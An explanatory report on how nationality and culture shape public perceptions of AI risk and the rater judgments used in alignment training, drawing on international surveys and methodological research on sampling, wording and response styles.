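# How National and Cultural Background Shapes Judgments of AI Risk and of What Alignment Should Aim At

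## What do surveys and training judgments measure, and why does it matter who is asked?

People in different countries disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is, whether they would let it make decisions for them, and how it should behave. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Companies that build AI systems also collect judgments, paying people to compare the systems' answers and training the systems partly on the results. The backgrounds of survey respondents and paid raters can therefore affect what governments and the public believe about AI and how AI systems behave.

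### Risk, trust and values

Questions about AI can call for different kinds of judgment. Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be, which may differ greatly from the actual risk. Trust in automation is willingness to rely on an automated system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. A value judgment is about what AI should do, such as whether a chatbot should give a frank medical opinion or send the user to a doctor. A prediction that AI will destroy most office jobs within ten years will turn out right or wrong, but it is much less clear that a preference for frank chatbots can be wrong.

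These judgments can differ in the same person. A driver can fear what AI will do to employment and still let the car park itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It treats reliance as behaviour that trust only partly determines. An operator with no time to switch on the automation will not use it, however much they trust it. *Trust Us* adds that people weigh their attitude towards the system against the risk they perceive, then form an intention to rely on it or not. So two people with the same opinion of a diagnostic program may act differently because one of them thinks a mistake would be worse.

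Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a machine can do. In their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. When comparing countries, we therefore can't tell whether a high level of trust reflects good information or naivety until we know which systems people had in mind.

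Surveys of attitudes to AI often don't make clear what they measure. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, though they mean different things. It also found that people tend to be more favourable where AI assists a human, as in medical diagnosis, than where it replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties. When a question asks about "AI" in general, each respondent has to choose which use to think about.

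### How raters' judgments enter an AI model

Alignment means making an AI system act as intended and in accordance with acceptable values. Its alignment target is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers train it to follow. Developers have tended to describe this target loosely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises AI companies for claiming to align their models with underspecified "human values" or with the formula "helpful, honest, and harmless".

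The best-known way of turning human judgments into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show raters, people whom they pay or invite to judge AI outputs, a user's message with two possible answers, and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer is brisk advice to practise and stop overthinking, while the other offers sympathy and then suggests a single run-through. The developers collect many such choices, called preference data, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would choose. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers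 earn higher scores. If the raters preferred the sympathetic answers, the finished model will tend to be sympathetic, even towards users who would have preferred the brisk version.

Human raters now do only part of this work. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, feedback from other AI models, and written specifications of how a model should behave. Developers use AI judges partly because of cost. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats their labels as relatively cheap and defines their bias as any departure of the AI judge's preferences from human ones. As for written rules, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the document directly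 in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses. A model's values therefore can't be inferred from its raters' nationalities alone, because the people who write the rules and those whose judgments shaped the AI judge also matter.

A rater's task resembles a survey question and has some of the same weaknesses. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF assumes that every rater has a preference and that the task captures it. But when raters are told to choose the more "helpful" answer, one may take the word to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive", so their disagreement reveals little about their values. Other raters may have no settled view and form one on the spot. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped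 for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that raters have stable preferences in many comparisons, where one answer is plainly better. The problems are concentrated in contested and value-laden questions, which are also the ones on which researchers would most want to compare cultures.

### What "country" stands for

Researchers usually report survey results by country, but differences between countries are not necessarily cultural. Nationality is legal membership of a state. Culture, in the usual academic sense, is a fairly stable set of values, beliefs, norms and traditions that a population shares. Respondents in Germany and Nigeria also differ in the language of the questionnaire, in income and in the political system they live under, so a gap between the two national averages does not by itself show which of these factors produced it. Borders also do not follow cultures closely. Britain, for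 example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of four work-related values, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Differences between countries accounted for between 16% and 21% of the variation (the intraclass correlation), depending on the value, and the remaining roughly 80% was within countries. Occupation accounted for more than country did for some values. Just seven occupational groups explained about half the variation in acceptance of unequal power. The data on individualism fell into four clusters, which followed wealth more than geography. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a builder a few blocks away.

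The 80% figure comes from sample averages, not individual answers, and averaging hides differences between individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a re-analysis of individual answers in which country explained only 1% to 7% of the variation. On the other hand, they had to merge some countries into regions, such as the Arab states, so some differences between countries were counted as differences within them. None of the four values they studied concerns AI.

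National averages can differ visibly even when only a small share of the variation in an attitude lies between countries. Suppose that share is 20% and answers follow a bell curve. A randomly chosen resident of a country one standard deviation above the mean of national averages will then outscore a randomly chosen resident of a country one standard deviation below it about 76% of the time. Nationality would be a usable guide to how a large group will answer, though a poor one to any individual's answer. Country is also the natural unit of comparison when the suspected cause is national, such as a law, a school system or a government's record as a regulator.

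### The WEIRD critique

Concern about who gets asked is older than modern AI. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) objected that behavioural scientists drew conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which they called WEIRD. They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 68% of the subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. Many of the subjects were students, and an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a person from outside the West.

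A narrow sample is a problem mainly when populations respond differently. Henrich and colleagues therefore also reviewed experiments that compared populations, and concluded that WEIRD subjects were often outliers, in fields from fairness and moral reasoning to visual perception. Even the strength of a textbook optical illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, varied between societies.

Their claim is more limited than its later use sometimes suggests. They took no position on what caused the differences and expected humans to share a great deal. They also left personal values out of the review because researchers already expected those to vary, and opinions about AI are surely closer to values than to optical illusions. Their test for generalizing from a narrow sample does carry over to AI. It requires either good evidence that populations vary little on the matter or a sample near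 the middle of the human range. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the imbalance did harm but doubted some of the differences. They suggested that people from different societies may behave differently in economic games because they understand the situation differently, not because of any deep psychological difference. Raters in AI training may likewise disagree because they understand "helpful" differently.

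The imbalance has shrunk somewhat since 2010. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* reports that psychological research now comes from a less WEIRD set of countries, mostly because of the many publications from China, but that Africa and Latin America remain severely underrepresented. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined five British journals from 2021 to 2023, where samples appear to have changed less. Of 1,293 samples, 67.6% were Western and another 13.1% had no stated country. Research on attitudes to AI has a similar imbalance. In the review by Biały and colleagues, 28.3% of the papers covered the United States, 8.4% covered China and 5.6% covered India.

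### When the mix of people changes the result

Whether a lopsided sample distorts a result is partly a matter of arithmetic. A pooled result is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the pool times that group's average answer:

pooled result = (share of group A × average of A) + (share of group B × average of B) + …

In a hypothetical example, 100 raters choose between a cautious answer and a frank one. The cautious answer is preferred by 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Only the share of raters from each group changes from row to row.

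| Raters from A | Raters from B | Prefer the cautious answer | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54% | cautious |
| 50 | 50 | 30 + 15 = 45% | frank |
| 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36% | frank |

The majority answer has changed even though nobody changed their mind. With two groups, the shift equals the change in A's share of the raters times the gap between the groups. Going from 80 to 50 raters from A, out of 100, moves the result by 0.3 × 30, or 9 points. If both groups had preferred the cautious answer at the same rate, changing the mix would not have moved the result.

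This is why the common complaint that AI companies rely on "mostly Western annotators" (raters) is incomplete. "Western" here means from North America, Western Europe, Australia or New Zealand, though the publics in these places differ a good deal. The complaint is about the share of raters who are Western. Showing that this share biases a model requires evidence that Western and other raters judge the same answers differently, and by how much. It also requires choosing a population to compare the pool with, whether the world's adults, a product's users or the citizens of one state, and that choice can't be made by arithmetic.

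Correcting each country's share may not be enough either. Petrutiu and colleagues note that participants on crowdsourcing platforms, where researchers hire people online for small tasks, tend to be younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than the populations they come from. Giving more weight to such participants from an underrepresented country would raise that country's share, but it would not make them typical of its population.

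### Forecasts and preference data

The make-up of a pool matters especially for experts' forecasts about AI and for the preference data developers use to train it. Errors in forecasts can be discovered later. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that experts expect 10% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2027 and 30% by 2040. If the experts' shared background misled them about 2027, a count that year can at least show that they were wrong. This check is weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, because governments have to act, or decline to act, long before the outcome is known.

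Preference data, unlike forecasts, have no date on which they can be checked against an outcome. If raters in one region like frank answers and users in another find them rude, the model is doing what its training rewarded, and it will keep doing so until someone asks people outside the rater pool. The case for widening the pool also differs between forecasts and values. New forecasters improve a forecast only if they know something the others do not or make different mistakes, because the outcome does not depend on who predicts it. When people are asked about values, the choice of whom to ask partly determines the answer.

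## In which countries do people worry about AI, and in which are they hopeful?

Public worry about AI tends to be highest in rich countries, especially English-speaking ones, and hope is highest in parts of Asia and Africa. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys, Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North America and Europe expect less of it. Some countries don't fit this pattern well. South Korea is rich, but its people are relatively unworried, and Brazilians are about as concerned as Americans. How hopeful or worried a country appears also depends on the survey question, because people can be excited about a product and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

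### Excited and nervous at the same time

The polling company Ipsos measures hope and worry separately in a yearly survey, the AI Monitor. For the fifth edition, published in June 2026, it questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries, mostly through online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. It asked them whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and, in another question, excited. The table gives the answers from five countries and the smallest possible share of respondents in each who said yes to both.

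| Country | Excited | Nervous | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | 23% |
| India | 79% | 63% | 42% |
| United States | 33% | 64% | 0% |
| Britain | 29% | 62% | 0% |
| Canada | 26% | 67% | 0% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. India's 79% and 63% add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents there must have been both excited and nervous. In the United States, Britain and Canada, the figures add up to less than 100%, so the minimum overlap is zero, though there was surely some. India's share of nervous respondents is similar to that of the United States, while its share of excited respondents is similar to China's. A single scale from worry to hope would put India near the middle, next to countries whose people have no strong feelings about AI.

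Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that an average of 50% of people across the 32 countries were nervous about AI. Britain was 12 points above that average, while Japan was well below it at 31%, less than half the Canadian figure. Younger New Zealanders had mixed feelings, as Indians did. In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the survey, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%).

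These averages have barely changed from a year earlier, when Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reported that 52% of respondents across 30 countries were excited about AI and 53% were nervous. Ipsos found one sudden shift in the survey's history, between the 2022 and 2023 editions, when ChatGPT appeared. Average opinion has changed little since then, although AI systems have become far more capable.

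### When people have to choose

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 25 countries in the first half of 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI*, published that October. It asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, and 5,023 Americans answered this question. Interviewers telephoned people in thirteen countries, including France, Japan and South Korea, and met them face to face in ten, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. In Australia and the United States, Pew used standing panels of randomly recruited members.

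Across the countries Pew surveyed, the median share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI was 34%. The median was 42% for those equally concerned and excited, and 16% for those mainly excited. Sweden counts as much as India in these medians, so they describe a typical country rather than a typical person.

About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted that the share was as low as 16% in South Korea and 19% in India. No more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country, including those where concern was low.

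Mixed feelings explain most of the apparent conflict between India's 19% in the Pew survey and the 63% of Indians who told Ipsos that AI products make them nervous. At least two-thirds of the nervous Indians in the Ipsos sample were also excited, and they would probably tell Pew that they feel both equally or are mainly excited. The questions also differed. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, while Pew asked about the increased use of AI in daily life. Many Indians may have had no strong feelings about that increase, since only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI.

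Pew's next round covered 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reported that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news summary of the survey, lists Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%) as the countries with the largest shares of people who were mainly concerned. More people were excited than concerned in Ghana, Nigeria, Bangladesh, South Korea and Israel. The first three are middle-income countries, which fits the income pattern, but South Korea and Israel are high-income. Brazil is also an exception, since it is a middle-income country where concern is as common as in the United States.

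Lower awareness of AI can't fully explain why people in poorer countries worry less about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, awareness did rise strongly with national income. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya. But within countries, people with less education had generally heard less about AI, and they were more concerned about it.

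Pew's data show more change over time than the Ipsos averages do, though only in some places. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of people in the United States who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The change is small but continues a longer rise. Older people still express concern more often than the young in most places, but young adults account for much of the recent increase, and АПН singles out Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. In 2025 young adults were the more hopeful group. In Israel, for example, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. If young adults keep growing more worried, the age gap will narrow and national levels of concern will rise. Comparing the medians of the two survey rounds would not reliably show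 this, because the set of countries changed.

Pew found that in most of the 37 countries it surveyed, more people were concerned than excited about AI. But five days after Pew published these results, the polling company Gallup reported that positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in its own survey (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

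Some of the difference may come from the choice of countries, but the wording probably matters more. Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, which most people did not choose, and the only hopeful answer it offers is excitement. Someone who finds AI useful and mildly interesting may not be excited by it. Gallup would count that person's positive feelings, but the same person might well tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited. The two headlines are therefore compatible, though neither shows that the world is simply optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The pollsters do agree on where worry is concentrated, since Diego-Rosell also found high levels of it in Western countries, so the broad ordering of countries is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

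Pew also asked people in its 2025 survey whether they trust particular governments to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% trusted their own country to do so, as did 74% in Indonesia and 72% in Israel. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their own country and 47% distrusting it. Only 22% of Greeks trusted theirs. People who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Trust in foreign regulators was lower on the whole, with a median of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

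### Jobs and inequality

People in different countries agree more about AI's effect on jobs than about AI in general. In every country in the 2026 Pew survey except Nigeria, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. The share expecting fewer jobs was 76% in Australia and South Korea, 71% in the United States, 68% in Greece, 61% in Canada and Britain, and 60% in France. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer. People in high-income countries were more likely than people in middle-income countries to expect losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

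In all 37 countries, according to АПН, more people thought that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. South Korea again came first, with 54% expecting a wider gap, followed by Australia with 52% and the United States with 46%. In most countries, 10% or fewer expected AI to reduce inequality. That share was highest in Pakistan, at 24%.

South Korea offers the clearest evidence that expecting harm from AI is different from feeling concerned about it. South Koreans are among the most likely people anywhere to expect AI to cause job losses and greater inequality, yet more of them are excited than concerned about AI in daily life. Perhaps they think the losses will be bearable or will fall on someone else, or they value the products enough to accept the damage. A government that measured only how South Koreans feel about AI would miss most of the harm they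 expect from it.

Workers also tend to be less pessimistic about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed nine Western countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Between 45% and 66% of people in each country thought that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and only 6% to 14% thought the opposite. But 16% to 27% of those in work were worried about their own current job. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found a similar split in the United States. Americans were among the most pessimistic of the 32 publics surveyed about AI's effect on the job market, but American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally.

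Perhaps people know their own work well enough to see what AI can't yet do in it, but rely on the news for everybody else's. They may also be overconfident. Results from the same country can therefore differ widely depending on whether people are asked about "jobs" or "your job". People worry more about their own work when asked to look further ahead. In the English-speaking countries YouGov surveyed, 33% to 36% of people were worried about their future careers, including 40% to 49% of 18- to 29-year-olds. In the five continental countries, 23% to 38% of that age group were worried.

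### English-speaking countries and the rest of the West

The career figures follow a pattern found in most of the YouGov survey. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 25% to 28% of people thought the benefits of AI would outweigh the drawbacks, and 31% to 36% thought the drawbacks would be greater. In the continental countries, no more than 27% expected mainly drawbacks. Spaniards were the most favourable, with 49% expecting mainly benefits, followed by Danes with 42%.

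The gap is widest on a few subjects. YouGov asked people what effect AI had had so far in 17 areas of life, and scored each area by subtracting the share who thought the effect negative from the share who thought it positive. Britain had the lowest score for job security, at −56, while Italy scored +6 and Spain +10. Britain was also lowest on creative culture, at −25, while Spain scored +30. Germany scored +43 on transport, where no other country exceeded +26. Scores for medicine were positive in all nine countries, from +21 to +50.

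Ipsos found the same division in 2025 and 2026. It reported that people in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain were more nervous about AI and less excited about it than people in other countries. Most Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Americans were also the most likely of any public surveyed to think that AI would make their country's economy worse. They may have seen less benefit at work, since 49% of American workers said that AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries.

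Other surveys show a less clear divide between English-speaking and continental countries. In Pew's 2025 results, Italians were as concerned as Americans, and Greeks were nearly as concerned. Pew and YouGov may differ on Italy because they asked different questions. YouGov asked about AI's effects to date in 17 areas, while Pew asked about its growing use, so an Italian could approve of the results so far and still dislike where AI is heading. In a 15-country poll by the British research firm Public First, which GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* described in June 2026, the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse. France came next, ahead of Britain and Germany. Together, the surveys best support the claim that the four English-speaking countries are reliably among the more negative, while continental countries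 vary a great deal.

The English language is unlikely to be the cause. English is the official language of Nigeria and Ghana, where Pew found more excitement than concern, and Nigeria had the most positive balance of opinion in the Public First poll. The four negative countries have much else in common, including high incomes, closely connected news media and many office workers.

These differences complicate the complaint that "mostly Western" raters shape AI models. A company could recruit only in the West and still get quite different attitudes to AI depending on whether it recruited in Spain or Britain. The gap in raters' preferences between a chatbot's answers may be smaller or larger than the gap in their attitudes to AI, but a single "Western" category would hide it either way.

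### Misuse, loss of control and catastrophe

Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people provides the broadest evidence on what people fear besides unemployment. Just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it above immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI were among the most common fears. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

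The 15 countries included richer ones, such as Japan, Poland and Singapore, and poorer ones, such as Indonesia, Mexico and Vietnam. After Nigerians, people in Vietnam, India and Brazil had the most positive views of AI's effect on society. Brazil's optimism is surprising because it is also among the most concerned countries in Pew's surveys. Brazilians may expect AI to improve society on balance but still feel uneasy about having more of it in their daily lives. A public can be both hopeful and afraid, as India's was in the Ipsos data.

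People worry about misuse and social harm even in countries that otherwise like AI. In all nine countries YouGov surveyed, more people thought AI had so far harmed than helped peace and security, national democracy, and news and the media. Disinformation is a particular concern in the United States, where Ipsos found that a majority expected AI to make it worse. These fears are about what people will do with AI, and most of them would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

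Loss of control is a different fear, that an AI system will act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Alignment research largely aims to prevent this, so it would be useful to know which publics take the danger seriously. Public First's finding suggests that many people do, but "takes control" is ambiguous. One respondent may be thinking of a machine that escapes human command, which could end in catastrophe, and another only of a bank that lets software refuse loans with nobody to appeal to.

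There is even less evidence on catastrophe itself. In the summer of 2025, YouGov asked people in its nine countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. These answers do not measure how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% would leave it out if three other causes seemed more likely, and someone who thought extinction practically impossible could still choose AI as the third most likely cause.

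The narrow range of 9% to 16% suggests that Western publics differ less about extinction than about jobs or the economy, although the format of the question may have narrowed the differences. None of YouGov's nine countries is in Asia, Africa or Latin America, so the one set of national figures on extinction leaves out the hopeful publics of India, Nigeria and Vietnam. The World Risk Poll has covered more than a hundred countries, but it asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people, so someone afraid of unemployment and someone afraid of extinction would give the same answer.

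## How much of the difference between countries is real?

Surveys can find different levels of worry about AI in two countries for reasons that have little to do with what people there think. In one country, the pollster may have reached mostly city-dwellers, asked a few years earlier, or used a word that sounds milder in translation. The findings that East Asians are at ease with AI and that Americans are wary of it hold up well when checked for such problems. The finding that people in poorer countries are hopeful about AI holds up less well, because it depends heavily on which question they are asked.

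### Who answers

Ipsos finds most of its respondents through online panels, so it mostly misses people who don't use the internet. This excludes few people in Canada or Britain but many in poorer countries. Ipsos acknowledges that its samples in 15 of its 32 countries, including China, India and Brazil, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It describes its Indian results as the views of a "higher socio economic class".

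Pollsters can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population in, say, age and education. Weighting fails if the missing people think differently from the respondents who stand in for them. For example, a retired farmer who has joined an internet panel may see AI differently from his neighbours who don't have a phone.

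Random recruitment works better because every member of the population has a known chance of selection and nobody can sign up on their own. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, considered only these probability samples. He gives an extreme example of how opt-in polls can go wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel. Opt-in panels can therefore mislead in rich countries too, although careless answers distort a rare opinion far more than a common one such as nervousness about AI.

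The broadest check on the online surveys, now a few years old, is Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), for which Gallup questioned 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. The national samples included people without internet access. Gallup asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said help and 28% said harm. The table gives the answers for six of the 15 regions. Most of those who gave neither answer had no opinion or did not know.

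| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% |
| Northern and Western Europe | 48% | 27% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

People in low-income regions were the most wary. In Kenya and Uganda, 57% of people expected AI to do mostly harm, and in Tanzania 62% did. Of the ten countries where expectations of help most exceeded expectations of harm, nine were rich and the other was China. The rich countries included South Korea (70% help, 15% harm), Finland (67% and 19%) and Japan (62% and 13%). The United States was unusual for a rich country, with 32% expecting help and 34% harm.

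Apart from East Asia and the United States, this is close to the reverse of what the newer surveys found. One possible reason is that online panels in poor countries reach mostly a hopeful minority. The World Risk Poll can be used to estimate roughly how much that matters. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without it. In Southern Asia, only 31% of people had used the internet in the past month. If Southern Asians followed the worldwide figures, 33% would expect AI to mostly help (0.31 × 44 + 0.69 × 28), but a pollster who reached only people online would report 44%.

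The panel would thus overstate hope by 11 points. The real effect may be smaller, since part of the worldwide gap arises because hopeful countries such as South Korea are also well connected. Even 11 points is much less than the 46 that separate Indians from Americans on Ipsos' question about excitement. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* likewise reports that people in emerging economies were more trusting of AI and more positive about using it, even after the researchers allowed for age and education.

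Pew's surveys give a stronger reason to doubt that sampling explains the whole difference. Pew interviewed Indians and Nigerians face to face in 2025, and only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI. Concern was still more widespread in high-income countries in 2026, as Lippert reported. Pew and Gallup both reached people who are not online, but poorer countries were among the most fearful in Gallup's 2021 survey and among the least concerned in Pew's.

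The remaining explanations are the five years between the surveys and the difference in their questions. Worldwide, the share of World Risk Poll respondents who expected AI to help went from 40% in 2019 to 39% in 2021, so there is no sign that opinion was becoming more hopeful before ChatGPT appeared. People who knew AI only as an idea in 2021 may have warmed to it once it could help with their homework or their English. Respondents to the two surveys may also have had quite different things in mind when asked about AI.

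### What people take "AI" to mean

In the World Risk Poll, Gallup's interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that this wording left room for many interpretations. Someone who had never knowingly used AI might well have pictured an independent robot, which sounds more threatening than a program that drafts letters.

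Gallup held 48 test interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain in late 2025, before it began asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, reports that interviewers asked people what AI meant to them and how they arrived at their answers. Participants generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the prediction systems that businesses use. Some South Africans called every kind of AI "ChatGPT".

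Defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused more people than it helped. Gallup replaced that definition with a list of common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and named tools that people in each country would know. Kenyans who answered in 2021 may therefore have been judging robots, whereas those answering today are probably judging chatbots.

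A drawback of naming local tools is that the question differs between countries. If the best-known tool in one country works badly in the local language, people there may rate AI poorly because of that tool. But identical wording would not guarantee that people understood the question the same way either. Gallup's first results use a definition that it still plans to test for comparability between countries.

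The test interviews also help explain why Gallup's results look more hopeful than Pew's. Gallup had tried asking whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, a choice much like Pew's but without a middle answer. Participants resisted choosing. An Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but uneasy about jobs and afraid that AI would one day kill people. Others were calm about their own future but worried about young people starting their careers.

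Gallup asks separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry, so people with mixed feelings can report both. Pew asks them to weigh one against the other.

The two pollsters also count different people. Gallup skips its questions about attitudes when a respondent has not heard of AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18 countries, most expected it to have a positive effect on their country. If 60% of a country's adults have heard of AI and 70% of those expect it to improve their lives, only 42% of all adults have said so.

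This filter changes little in countries where nearly everyone has heard of AI. In poorer countries it can remove many people, which makes the country look more hopeful if those people would have been warier than the rest. The World Risk Poll suggests they might have been, because people without internet access were more likely to expect harm (32%) than help (28%).

Pew puts its question to everyone, including people who have heard nothing at all about AI (a median of 14%; Pew Research Center, 2025). But *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in some countries, people who knew less about AI or went online less often were also less likely to answer. In the World Risk Poll, 38% of people without internet access had no opinion or did not know, compared with 27% of people with access. A low level of concern may therefore partly reflect how many people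 have not formed a view.

Even within one country, the wording of a question can change survey results as much as nationality does. Roser compared five surveys of Americans from 2026. In Pew's survey, 9% said they were more excited than concerned about AI, while 34% told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more good than harm. Much of the difference comes from Pew's middle answer, which 37% of its respondents chose.

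Answers about catastrophe vary even more with the question asked. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. When YouGov asked earlier about the likeliest causes of human extinction, no more than 16% of Americans picked robots or AI.

All five surveys that Roser compared found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI. Surveys are most likely to agree where opinion leans heavily to one side. In India, where many people are both excited and nervous, a change in wording could more easily turn a favourable result into an unfavourable one.

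### Habits of answering

A response style is a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question is about, such as agreeing with statements or avoiding extremes. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that AI products make them nervous and, separately, that AI products make them excited. A population that tends to agree with statements will score high on both, and India's results (79% excited, 63% nervous) seem to fit this pattern.

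A habit of agreeing raises both the excited share and the nervous share, so subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes much of its effect. The result is +16 for India, +43 for China and −31 for the United States. Indians remain far more favourable than Americans, so the habit can't account for the gap between them, though it may well account for some of India's nervousness.

Politeness and caution are harder to correct for. In China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Gallup could not ask the World Risk Poll's questions about discrimination. People there may also hesitate to criticise a technology their governments promote, which would make them look more hopeful than they are, however the pollster phrased the question.

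Psychologists have often found that Japanese respondents favour the middle of a scale. This tendency could affect results from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which puts the same questions to national samples around the world. Its latest round asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having an operation performed by a robot. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) counts answers from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, and finds Japan and South Korea consistently more at ease than other countries. A Japanese respondent who disliked the idea but answered 4, near the middle of the scale, would not have counted as uncomfortable.

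The World Risk Poll asked people to choose between help and harm rather than give a rating on a scale. Japanese and South Koreans were still among the most hopeful people in the world, so their lack of worry does not seem to come from a tendency to pick middle answers.

Self-ratings can also make countries look more alike than they are, because people usually compare themselves with those around them. A Finn and a Filipino who both say they are "somewhat worried" may each mean that they worry more than other people in their own country. If Filipinos worry more in general, the identical answers hide a difference.

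People tend to rate themselves by comparison with those around them, which can hide differences between cultures. *What's wrong with cross-cultural comparisons of subjective Likert scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) called this the reference-group effect. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but self-rating questionnaires did not show this. When the researchers changed the group with which people compared themselves, the expected difference grew. The effect probably distorts answers to questions such as "how worried are you?" more than answers to a question about whether AI will help or harm.

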